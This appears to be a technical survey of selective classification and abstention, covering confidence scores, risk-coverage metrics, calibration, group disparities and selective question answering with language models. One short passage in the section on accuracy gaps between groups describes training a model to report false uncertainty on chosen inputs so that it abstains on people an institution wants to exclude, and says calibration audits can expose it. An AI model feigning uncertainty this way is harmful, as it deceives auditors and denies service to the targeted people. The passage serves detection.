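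The benchmark uses one network architecture per dataset and includes no dataset larger than about 300,000 examples. Pugnana and colleagues trained on a single split of each dataset and resampled only the test set, so the significance tests do not account for variation between training runs. The benchmark also leaves out models built from decision trees, which often do better than neural networks on tabular data.

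### When a learned selector could help

If a network's largest output ranks inputs by their true probability of error, no other score can do better. A learned selector can help only when this ranking is wrong and other information can correct it. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the classifier gave A the higher score but was right about B more often, so a selector that also used the predicted label could rank B above A.

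*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) turns this condition into a test. It trains an image classifier on 80% of the training data and uses the rest to train a small second network to predict the classifier's loss from the 512 numbers in the classifier's last internal layer. If the second network ranks inputs better than the softmax output does, the difference measures the ranking errors that a learned selector could correct. The paper concludes that the classifier's ranking is effectively ideal whenever the second network does no better. This conclusion is too strong, because a small network may miss information that a larger one would use, and the last layer may have discarded information that was in the image.

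A selector, like the two-stage rejector, needs examples of errors, and the held-out 20% provides them. SelectiveNet trains its selection head on the same images as its predictor, so few errors remain to learn from late in training, which is a likely reason for its weakness. But holding data back leaves the classifier less to learn from, which probably contributed to the poor results of Franc and colleagues' two scores, whose classifiers were trained on only half of the training data.

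The best recent evidence for a learned selector comes from *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026). It confirmed Feng and colleagues' finding for earlier methods, then trained a SelectiveNet-style selector with softmax response as a guide. On ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-100, this selector did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did with softmax response. The paper suggests that ImageNet's greater variety makes the softmax outputs more accurate during training, and so a better guide. But the comparison changes both the classifier and the selector, so it doesn't isolate the selector's contribution as Feng and colleagues' test did.

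A selector can also use information that a single softmax output doesn't contain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) saves copies of the network during training and scores an input by how much the copies' predicted labels disagree with the final network's.

In regression, where the model predicts a number, there is no softmax output to use as a confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on 1,030 samples of concrete, predicting strength from the ingredients and age. They compared it with the only alternative they considered practical, which uses the variation between repeated passes with dropout. At full coverage the two methods had similar mean squared errors, 38.5 and 39.0. At 70% coverage SelectiveNet's error was 27.9 and dropout's was 33.7. SelectiveNet needed one pass per prediction, while dropout needed 200.

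## 2019 to 2025: How good confidence scores are and how that is measured

Feng and colleagues could compare softmax response with learned selectors directly because the scores all came from the same network. Comparing scores from different networks is harder because researchers have to decide which property of a score to measure and how to allow for differences in the networks' accuracy.

Confidence scores are judged on ranking and calibration. Ranking is good if right answers score higher than wrong ones, and calibration is good if answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A score can have either property without the other. If a classifier is right on 70% of inputs and gives every answer a score of 0.7, its score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to reject. If it instead gives 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one, its ranking is perfect but its calibration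 is poor.

### What rescaling changes

Squaring the ten scores in the first section did not change any of the selective risks. Any strictly increasing function t leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged, because t(s) ≥ t(τ) exactly when s ≥ τ, so the threshold t(τ) accepts the same inputs as τ did. Calibration can still change. The ten scores average 0.817 although only 70% of the predictions are right, and squaring them lowers the average to 0.692, close to the accuracy.

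Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. With all ten predictions in one bin, squaring the scores reduces the error from 0.117 to 0.008.

Calibration still matters when a user sets the threshold from a rejection cost c, as in Chow's rule. At c = 0.2 the threshold is 0.8, which accepts six of the original scores but only four of the squared ones.

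The most common way to calibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output z_k by the same constant T before the softmax function. With two labels, this is a strictly increasing transformation of the softmax response, so it can't change the ranking. With three or more labels it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

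| Raw outputs | Softmax response, T = 1 | Softmax response, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

Raising the temperature gives more weight to labels that score well below the top label. The first input has two such labels and the second has only one, so the first input's confidence falls more and their confidence ranking reverses.

Rabanser and Papernot expect such reversals to be very rare because two inputs tie only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, since a pair that has crossed over stays reversed at temperatures beyond the tie. The number of reversals depends on how many pairs cross between T = 1 and the temperature the user picks, which only tests can establish. The tests they cite gave conflicting results. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that calibration can make rejection worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023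 that temperature scaling can improve it.

A correction can change the ranking much more if it treats inputs with the same score differently. In the earlier example with classes A and B, the classifier gave A the higher score but was right about B more often. Calibrating each class separately swaps the two scores, so the system accepts B first, as it did with a separate threshold for each class. But according to Rabanser and Papernot, Le-Coz and colleagues found in 2024 that two methods of this kind, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling, consistently made ranking worse, probably because they fit many more constants than temperature scaling does.

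Calibration can also damage a ranking by creating ties. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in a range with one number. If it gave the five most confident of the ten predictions a score of 0.8, the system could no longer pick out the top three, which are all correct. Choosing three of the five at random would raise the expected selective risk at 30% coverage from 0% to 20%.

### Separating ranking from accuracy

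Because AURC reflects accuracy as well as ranking, it can mislead when two classifiers differ in accuracy. Let a be the accuracy at full coverage. On a large test set, a perfect ranking makes no errors up to coverage a, and the lowest possible AURC is

AURC* = 1 − a + a·ln a.

A classifier with 80% accuracy and a perfect confidence ranking has an AURC of 0.021. One with 98% accuracy and random confidence scores has an AURC of 0.020, so it looks slightly better.

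Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv also proposed subtracting this lowest value. The result is the excess AURC. For the ten predictions it is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088. (The formula gives 0.050 for the lowest value at 70% accuracy. The difference comes from having only ten predictions.)

Excess AURC still depends on accuracy. Random scores have an expected AURC of 1 − a, where a is accuracy, so their excess AURC is −a·ln a. This is 0.02 at 98% accuracy and 0.18 at 80%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva therefore proposed rescaling excess AURC so that 0 is the best possible value and 1 is the expected value for random scores. The ten predictions score 0.38 on this scale.

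Another measure, the AUROC for failure detection, does not measure accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten predictions contain 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The score orders 16 of them correctly, so the AUROC is 0.76. Suppose someone improves the classifier so that it also gets the tenth prediction right. No selective risk rises, and the risk at full coverage falls from 30% to 20%. Yet the AUROC falls to 9/16, or 0.56, because the wrong answer that was easiest to detect is gone, so a developer who chose between the two classifiers by AUROC would pick the worse one.

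### Counting errors over all inputs

Traub and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risks should not be averaged at all. Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, so one confident error greatly raises every low-coverage point of the curve. On a large test set, an error at position u in the confidence ordering, from 0 (most confident) to 1 (least confident), adds to AURC in proportion to ln(1/u). An error in the most confident 1% of predictions therefore counts at least 6.6 times as much as one in the middle.

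The generalised risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all inputs, not just the answered ones. Chow plotted it against the reject rate in 1970. The area under this curve, the AUGRC, weights an error by 1 − u, where u is the error's position in the confidence ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. An error at the top therefore counts twice as much as one in the middle. For the ten predictions, the generalised risk is 0 at the first three thresholds, then 0.1 four times, 0.2 twice and 0.3 once. The average is 0.11, compared with 0.06 for the best possible order.

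On n predictions with e errors, the area has a simple form:

AUGRC = (number of misordered pairs + e(e + 1)/2) / n².

The example has five misordered pairs and three errors, which gives (5 + 6)/100. The second term depends only on accuracy, so the excess over the best value counts misordered pairs. On a large test set the formula becomes

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

This always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. AURC can rise in such cases, as two more invented sets of ten predictions show.

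| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.13 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.194 | 0.22 |

The third classifier is less accurate than the second and orders fewer pairs correctly, yet its AURC and excess AURC are lower. The second classifier's error at rank 1 alone adds 0.293 to its AURC, almost as much as the third classifier's four errors combined add to its own.

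Whether this is a flaw depends on the use. At 30% coverage the second classifier gets one of its three answers wrong and the third gets none wrong, so a user who plans to answer only the safest inputs should prefer the third. AURC gives such cases much more weight than AUGRC does. A user who already knows the range of coverage is better off comparing selective risks within it. Traub and colleagues similarly suggest computing the area over only the relevant range.

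The choice of measure affected published comparisons. One study ranked 13 confidence scores by each area measure on six datasets, all taken from a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues. The top three scores changed on five of the six datasets. The study repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance in the test data is an unlikely cause. However, it also tuned some settings separately for each measure, so part of the change may come from comparing slightly different systems.

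In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better AUROC than a score based on dropout, but a worse AURC. Only four of Deep Gamblers' 446 errors were among the 27% of images it was most confident about, but those four caused large peaks in the selective risk. The confident errors of both methods were on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. AURC may therefore penalise a classifier heavily for a few labelling mistakes in the test set.

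### Comparisons of scores

Jaeger and colleagues found in a 2023 comparison that softmax response was hard to beat in practice, which agrees with the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues. But softmax response works better in some networks than in others. Galil and colleagues compared 523 trained ImageNet classifiers in the same year, and their main chart covers AUROC values from about 0.78 to 0.88. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the formula above gives an AUGRC of 0.055 at the low end of that range and 0.039 at the high end, where the best possible is 0.020. Choosing a different network can therefore remove nearly half of the excess over the best possible value. Training choices that raise accuracy don't always improve the ranking, and Rabanser and Papernot cite Galil and colleagues for the finding that pre-training sometimes makes selective classification worse.

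Cattelan and Silva studied networks whose softmax response ranks answers unusually badly and found that changing the confidence score after training can fix the ranking. The network's predictions stay the same, so any improvement comes from the ranking alone. The new score has to use more than the softmax response, because a strictly increasing function of it would leave the order unchanged.

Ensembles often rank well, but they require training several good networks. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* tests this under differentially private training, which adds noise so that the trained network reveals little about any single training example. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. The table shows the excess AURC on CIFAR-10, which is the area between the measured curve and the curve for a perfect ranking.

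| Score | No privacy | ε = 7 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.019 | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.007 | 0.099 | 0.222 |
| Disagreement between copies saved during one training run | 0.009 | 0.098 | 0.152 |

The ensemble goes from best to worst because its five networks share one privacy allowance, so each has to train with more noise. The saved copies come from a single run and need no extra allowance. Abstaining can make up for some of the accuracy lost to privacy, but on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7, the private networks matched an ordinary network's full-coverage accuracy only when they answered between 22% and 29% of the images. At ε = 1, only the method with saved copies could match it, at 4% coverage.

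Rabanser concluded that all the methods become worse at identifying their correct answers as privacy gets stronger. Excess AURC alone can't establish this, because private networks are also less accurate, and even random scores have a higher excess AURC at lower accuracy in this range.

### Splitting the gap to a perfect selector

A score may be far from perfect for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Rabanser and Papernot compare the real system with a perfect selector, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is a, the perfect selector's accuracy at coverage φ is 100% when φ is at most a, and a/φ above that. The gap is how far the real system's accuracy falls below this at the same coverage. For the ten predictions, it is 25 percentage points at 40% coverage and 12.5 points at 80%. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals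 the excess AURC.

They bound the gap by a sum of four terms, plus a fifth for imperfect training and changes in the data:

- Label noise is the average of 1 − max p_k(x), the error rate that would remain with the best possible predictor.
- The limited-model term measures how far the actual classifier falls short of that predictor.
- Ranking error is the extra selective risk from accepting the wrong inputs, compared with accepting the same share of inputs in order of r(x), the true probability of error.
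- The finite-data term is of order √(ln(1/δ)/n) for n test examples, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails.

The printed theorem is wrong for some classifiers. For two labels, it defines the limited-model term as the difference between the probability that the prediction is right and the probability that the label is 1. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.1 for every input and the classifier always answers 1. Both probabilities are 0.1, so the term is zero even though the classifier always picks the less likely label. The bound on the gap is 0.1, but the true gap at 10% coverage is 0.9. Replacing the probability that the label is 1 with the probability of the most likely label makes the term 0.8 and corrects the theorem.

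The repaired bound is still loose. It averages the first two terms over the inputs the system accepts, where they already add up to the whole selective risk, and then adds the ranking error on top. Averaging them over A*, the inputs that an ideal ranking by r(x) would accept, gives an exact split:

selective risk = label noise on A* + model shortfall on A* + ranking error.

At coverages up to a, the perfect selector makes no errors, so this sum is also the gap.

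In the earlier example with classes A and B, at 50% coverage, the system accepts only class A and is wrong 30% of the time. An ideal ranking would accept class B, where the system is wrong 10% of the time. If the best possible predictor would be wrong on 5% of class B, the 30-point gap consists of 5 points of label noise, 5 points from the limited model and 20 points of ranking error. Correcting the scores could remove 20 points, and a better classifier could remove another 5. Removing the last 5 would require more informative inputs.

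The finite-data term affects how precisely one can measure the gap. With 1,000 accepted test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability that the measured accuracy is within about 4 points of the true accuracy. At 10% coverage, 1,000 accepted inputs require a test set of 10,000.

### Which remedies reduce which part

Rabanser and Papernot tested the terms one at a time. For label noise, they used an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, and the curve moved away from the perfect one as they increased the overlap between the crescents. The curve was also further from perfect on the CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed about most. For the limited model, they compared small, medium and large networks on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 196 types of car. The larger networks' curves were closer to the perfect one.

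The experiment on ranking error compared softmax response with temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble of five networks. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and the ensemble reduced it most. Both also change the classifier's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their gain comes from better ranking.

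The second network described in the previous section, which predicts the classifier's loss, gives some further evidence. On CIFAR-10, it gained almost no advantage over any method's own confidence during training. On CIFAR-100, it gained a large advantage over softmax response, with or without temperature scaling, and almost none over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photographs, it gained little over the ensemble but more over the other methods. However, Rabanser and Papernot plotted the change in this advantage since the first pass through the data, so a small change could hide an advantage present from the start.

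They also tested the effect of changes in the data by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, to the CIFAR-10 test images and by evaluating a tumour detector on tissue from a different hospital. The gap widened as the corruption became more severe, because the networks grew confident in wrong answers. None of the scores above corrects for this.

Finally, they tested the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions. The confidence score was the model's probability for the first token of its answer. They concluded that the larger model had a smaller gap. The last two columns compare the published values with the excess AURC that random scores would have at the same accuracy.

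| Test and model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC, random scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU, 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

The ratio hardly changes, so the larger model's gap is smaller because it makes fewer errors. By this measure, the larger model is no better at ranking its answers.

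Rabanser and Papernot also split the MMLU questions by difficulty. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random scores have an expected excess AURC of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence score was nearly useless there. They attribute this to label noise. But they chose the quarters by how far people and language models agreed, so the noisiest quarter probably also includes questions that are merely hard for language models.

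### Accuracy gaps between groups

All of these measures average over the whole population. Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstaining can widen the difference in accuracy between groups of people, even when it makes the system more accurate overall. They explained this using the margin, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. A system with threshold τ answers if the margin is at least τ or at most −τ, so a group's accuracy on answered inputs is

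P(M ≥ τ) / (P(M ≥ τ) + P(M ≤ −τ)),

where M is the margin of a random member of that group.

In this invented example, the margins in each of three groups are normally distributed with variance 1. The first group makes up 80% of the population and the other two 10% each.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy, all answered | Accuracy, τ = 1 | Coverage, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
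| Second | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Third | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Everyone | | 77% | 89% | 48% |

Abstaining raises overall accuracy by 12 points but lowers the third group's accuracy by 8. At a given confidence m, the odds that an answer is right are e^(2μm), where μ is the group's average margin. More confident answers are therefore more reliable when μ is positive but less reliable when it is negative, in which case raising the threshold keeps the least reliable answers. Abstaining helps both the first and second groups, but the gap between them widens from 24 points to 27.

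A group can have a negative average margin if the classifier relies on a cue that is misleading for that group. For example, a network might learn to recognise a lung disease from the tube used to treat it. It would then be confidently wrong about patients who have the disease but haven't been treated. Setting a separate threshold for this group doesn't help, because accuracy on the group falls as the threshold rises. The group needs a better classifier, or people have to take over all of its cases.

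The groups also differ in coverage. In the example, the system answers about half of the cases from the first group and a third of those from the others, so members of the smaller groups have to wait for a person more often. Rabanser and Papernot recommend reporting each part of the gap separately for each group and documenting what happens to the rejected cases.

An institution could deliberately make its model abstain on people it doesn't want to serve. Rabanser showed in his thesis that someone can train a model to report false uncertainty on chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high. Checking calibration can expose this. If a model gives the members of one group a confidence of 60% but is right about them 95% of the time, its uncertainty is not genuine. The check works only if the auditor's data include enough people from that group.

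## 2020 to 2022: Selective question answering in language processing

Researchers in language processing took up selective prediction in earnest around 2020, and at first they could use the existing theory almost unchanged because many of their tasks were classification. In natural language inference, for example, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so K is 3. Question answering was usually extractive, meaning that the model answers a question by picking a span (a run of consecutive words) from a passage. A passage of 120 words contains 7,260 spans, so K is large, but the passage fixes the list of candidates before the model answers. The model gives every span a probability, and its answer is correct if it exactly matches the reference answer. Softmax response, coverage and selective risk therefore apply just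 as they do to images.

### A model that meets unfamiliar questions

Users often ask questions unlike those in the training data. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested how well a model abstains when some questions are of this kind. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other collections, which included trivia, questions about news articles, and questions that need several steps of reasoning. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, 40% to 48% of the questions in four of the other collections, and 18% in the fifth.

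They addressed this by training a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five largest span probabilities. It learned from 1,600 SQuAD questions that BERT had not trained on and 1,600 questions from one of the other collections, which was never the one used for testing. The table averages results over all 20 ways of choosing one collection for training and another for testing.

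| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
| Softmax response, BERT also trained on 2,000 unfamiliar questions | 51.8% | 22.8% | 0.196 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.193 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and unfamiliar questions | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

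At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered 56% of the questions, compared with 48% for softmax response. Most of this gain didn't depend on unfamiliar data. A calibrator trained on the same number of questions from SQuAD alone gained 5.4 percentage points over softmax response, and replacing half of those questions with unfamiliar ones added another 2.4.

The calibrator relied mainly on the span probabilities. Without them, its coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6%. Removing the passage length lowered coverage to 51.7%, while removing the answer length barely changed it. Passage length varies a lot between datasets, so it helps indicate where a question came from. Garris and Wilson's second network in 1992 had no such extra information.

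Dropout also worked well but required 30 times as much computation. Averaging the answer's probability over 30 passes gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy without a calibrator, and a calibrator that used these averages reached 60.0%. Scoring answers by the variance between passes gave only 24.5%, probably because an answer with a low probability on every pass also has a low variance and is therefore scored as reliable.

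The calibrator helped most when its unfamiliar training questions resembled the test questions. Training it on either of the two trivia collections, which both use snippets from the web, helped on the other, but no collection helped much with the questions that need several steps of reasoning. A developer who already has labelled questions from the collection that users will draw on would do better to train BERT on them, which gave an AURC of 0.164 with softmax response, compared with 0.179 for a calibrator trained on the same kind of data.

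### Thresholds and rankings fail separately

BERT's softmax response was lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match its drop in accuracy. At a softmax response of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions. A single threshold therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. A perfect detector that rejected every unfamiliar question would give 50% coverage at 81% accuracy, slightly better than softmax response. The calibrator does better still because it can accept some of the many unfamiliar questions that BERT answers correctly.

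In the next example, the figures for a score of 0.6 come from Kamath and colleagues, and the others are invented. Each row covers 100 questions.

| Questions | Score | Share answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9 | 95% |
| Familiar | 0.6 | 80% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.9 | 70% |
| Unfamiliar | 0.6 | 45% |

Suppose an operator tests the system on familiar questions and chooses a threshold of 0.9, which gives a selective risk of 5%. If all the new questions are unfamiliar, the selective risk at that threshold is 30%. The threshold no longer keeps the risk at 5%, but the ranking is still correct, because the system is still more likely to be right on questions scored 0.9 than on questions scored 0.6.

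If the new questions include both familiar and unfamiliar ones, the ranking is wrong too. The score puts unfamiliar questions at 0.9 ahead of familiar ones at 0.6, although BERT is right less often on them. A new labelled sample from the mixture would reveal the true error rates but would not correct the ranking. No threshold on this score keeps selective risk within 15%, because accepting only the questions scored 0.9 already gives 17.5%. A selector that could tell the two kinds apart would accept only the familiar questions, for 50% coverage at a risk of 12.5%.

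Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions. The calibrator clearly outperformed softmax response on mixed tests but had almost no advantage when the test contained only one kind of question.

Their coverage figures measure only the ranking, because they read the threshold for 80% accuracy off the test results. An operator with only SQuAD questions could not do that. BERT answers 81% of those correctly, so a threshold chosen on them for 80% accuracy would accept every answer, and accuracy on the mixture would average about 60%. The guarantees from the 2017 method and its successors don't prevent this, because they assume that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled ones.

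Kamath and colleagues also tested whether the same scores could identify questions that the passage doesn't answer. Their calibrator scored 54.0% on a version of SQuAD with such questions, only slightly above the 48.9% of a baseline that always gives the most common response. These questions look very similar to answerable ones, so a model trained without them is unlikely to be less confident on them.

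They also read 100 of the calibrator's most confident errors for each of two pairs of collections. In one pair, 62% of these were valid alternative answers or slightly different spans that should have counted as correct, compared with 34% in the other. The assumption that each question has one accepted answer was thus already unreliable when models extracted spans, and it became a much bigger problem once they composed answers freely.

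### Penalising wrongly ordered confidences

The calibrator repairs the ranking after training. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, tried to improve it during training by adding a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

λ · Σ max(0, s_i − s_j)²

The sum runs over pairs in which the model gets example i wrong and example j right, s is the softmax response, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a wrong answer scores 0.9 and a right one scores 0.6, the pair adds 0.09λ. If the right answer scores higher, the pair adds nothing. Comparing all pairs in the training set would take too long, so the penalty covers only pairs within each batch of 32 examples. A second version compares examples by their average error so far in training, instead of by whether the model gets them right or wrong.

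They tested four models, including two sizes of BERT, on three sentence-pair classification tasks. The penalty left accuracy roughly unchanged and lowered the AURC by about 10% on average. This average overstates the improvement because it uses whichever version did better on the evaluation data in each case. With the smaller BERT on one task, for example, the first version lowered the AURC by 11% and the second raised it by 2%.

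Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, repeated the comparison with ten training runs on each of six tasks. Results varied considerably from run to run, and the penalty was not clearly better than softmax response. But they could fit only 8 or 16 examples in a batch. If the model gets 10% of its training examples wrong, a batch of 8 contains about 5 pairs of a wrong and a right answer on average, and a batch of 32 contains about 89. Their results improved when the batch size increased from 8 to 16, so the penalty may need larger batches to work.

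The two studies also disagree about dropout. Xin and colleagues used the variance over ten passes and found dropout worse than softmax response in nearly every test. Gu and Hopkins used 30 passes and estimated that dropout ranks answers better in 62% to 85% of trials. Dropout was worse for all four models on one of Xin and colleagues' test sets, whose sentence pairs came from sources absent from the training data. Gu and Hopkins didn't test on such data.

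Xin and colleagues also tested a different kind of novelty. They removed the "neither" label from an inference task during training but kept pairs with that label in the test, where they made up about a third of the examples. BERT's accuracy was 63.9% when it had to choose one of the two labels it was trained on. Treating every low-confidence answer as "neither" raised accuracy to only 70.6%, even with the best threshold for the test data. Recognising every "neither" pair would have given roughly 95%, so the softmax response detected only a small part of the novelty.

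### Seventeen datasets

Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, asked whether any method consistently beat softmax response. They trained BERT on six datasets and tested it on familiar data, unfamiliar data and adversarial data, which researchers had built to mislead such models. The table gives the AURC for three of the six training datasets. DNLI is an inference dataset drawn from dialogue.

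| Trained on | Test data | Softmax response | Dropout, 30 passes | Random-forest calibrator | BERT as calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Familiar | 0.067 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.147 |
| SQuAD | Unfamiliar | 0.467 | 0.444 | 0.459 | 0.603 |
| SQuAD | Adversarial | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.333 | 0.479 |
| Duplicate questions | Familiar | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Duplicate questions | Unfamiliar | 0.317 | 0.236 | 0.311 | 0.383 |
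| Duplicate questions | Adversarial | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.612 | 0.603 |
| DNLI | Familiar | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.039 | 0.055 |
| DNLI | Unfamiliar | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.524 | 0.536 |
| DNLI | Adversarial | 0.519 | 0.532 | 0.529 | 0.581 |

No method was best in every setting. Dropout helped a great deal when a model trained to detect duplicate questions had to judge pairs of news sentences, but hardly at all on unfamiliar inference data. Varshney and colleagues wrote that every alternative did worse than softmax response on adversarial data. Most of their averages support this, but dropout and the random forest were slightly ahead on question answering.

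The calibrator that read the whole text usually performed worst. The random forest made a large improvement only on familiar DNLI data, where it nearly halved the AURC by using the predicted label. BERT was right on 94% of its "follows" answers but only 76% of its "neither" answers, so the label could be used to identify answers that were more likely to be wrong, much like setting a separate threshold for each class. This advantage almost disappeared on unfamiliar data.

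These results don't contradict those of Kamath and colleagues, although they seem to. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on familiar data and tested them only on unfamiliar data. Kamath and colleagues had also found almost no advantage from a calibrator when the test data didn't mix the two.

The results suggest that the ranking gets worse even when all the data are unfamiliar. If their SQuAD model was about as accurate as Kamath and colleagues' model on each collection, softmax response scores about 0.3 on SQuAD and 0.6 on the unfamiliar collections, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one. The model trained on duplicate questions had an average selective risk of 0.61 on the adversarial data, which is worse than random guessing between the two labels. That classifier needs replacing for such data, and a better confidence score would help little.

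### Later tests on larger models

The BERT models in these studies had a few hundred million parameters at most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on factual questions, which the models answered without a passage. The average log-probability of the answer's words, the closest equivalent of softmax response, performed worst of the scores they tested. When the system withheld a fixed share of answers according to this score, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when it withheld the same share according to how much several sampled answers differed in meaning. So the simple baseline that had been hard to beat when models chose among fixed candidates was easy to beat when they composed their own answers.

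Training can also affect the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, although a small classifier refitted to the model's internal state kept most of the ability to separate right from wrong answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) had reported a similar effect. When a model was fine-tuned on example solutions and a second model ranked its attempts, abstaining on 30% of problems cut the error rate about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%. For a model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, the reduction was only threefold.

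Abstention still helps much stronger models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that dropping the least confident 10% of attempts raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points across 36 combinations of model and task. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on tasks in simulated apps, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 89.2%. Dropping a tenth of the attempts could have raised it to at most 89.4%, so nearly all of the dropped attempts were failures. A model's own stated confidence is a cruder guide. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), rejecting more answers by stated confidence stopped helping once about half had been rejected.

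Data that differ from the training data remain a problem for larger models. *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images, mixing familiar questions with harder ones from another dataset. As the share of harder questions grew, accuracy fell at the same rate for every method, and so did coverage at 1% risk. One training method kept the model better calibrated throughout, but its coverage fell by as many points as with ordinary training.

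Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether they could solve a problem. They scored these decisions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the problems a model can solve and those it can't, and is 1 for perfect decisions. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.78 on mathematics after training on science, almost as good as the 0.80 it scored after training on mathematics. But it scored only 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science and 0.42 before any of this training. How well the skill transfers still depends on which data the developer has, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' calibrator.

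## 2022 to 2026: Free-form answers and the assumptions they violate

A language model that writes its own answer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than choosing from a list, and almost any sequence of tokens is possible. Such text can violate all seven assumptions of Chow's analysis.

| Chow's assumption | What happens with free-form text |
|---|---|
| The labels form a finite list and exclude one another | Many strings have the same meaning |
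| One label is correct | Several different answers can be right |
| An answer is entirely right or entirely wrong | A summary or biography can be partly right |
| Every answer has a probability | The model assigns probabilities to strings, which depend on wording and length |
| The system makes one decision per input | It can stop at any token or remove single claims |
| Inputs come from a stable source | Users bring texts and questions unlike the training data |
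| The cost of abstaining is known | The cost varies with the user, the mistake and the work already done |

### Many strings with one meaning

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model can write four answers.

| Answer | Probability of the string | Probability of the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.15 | 0.60 |
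| "Lyon" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

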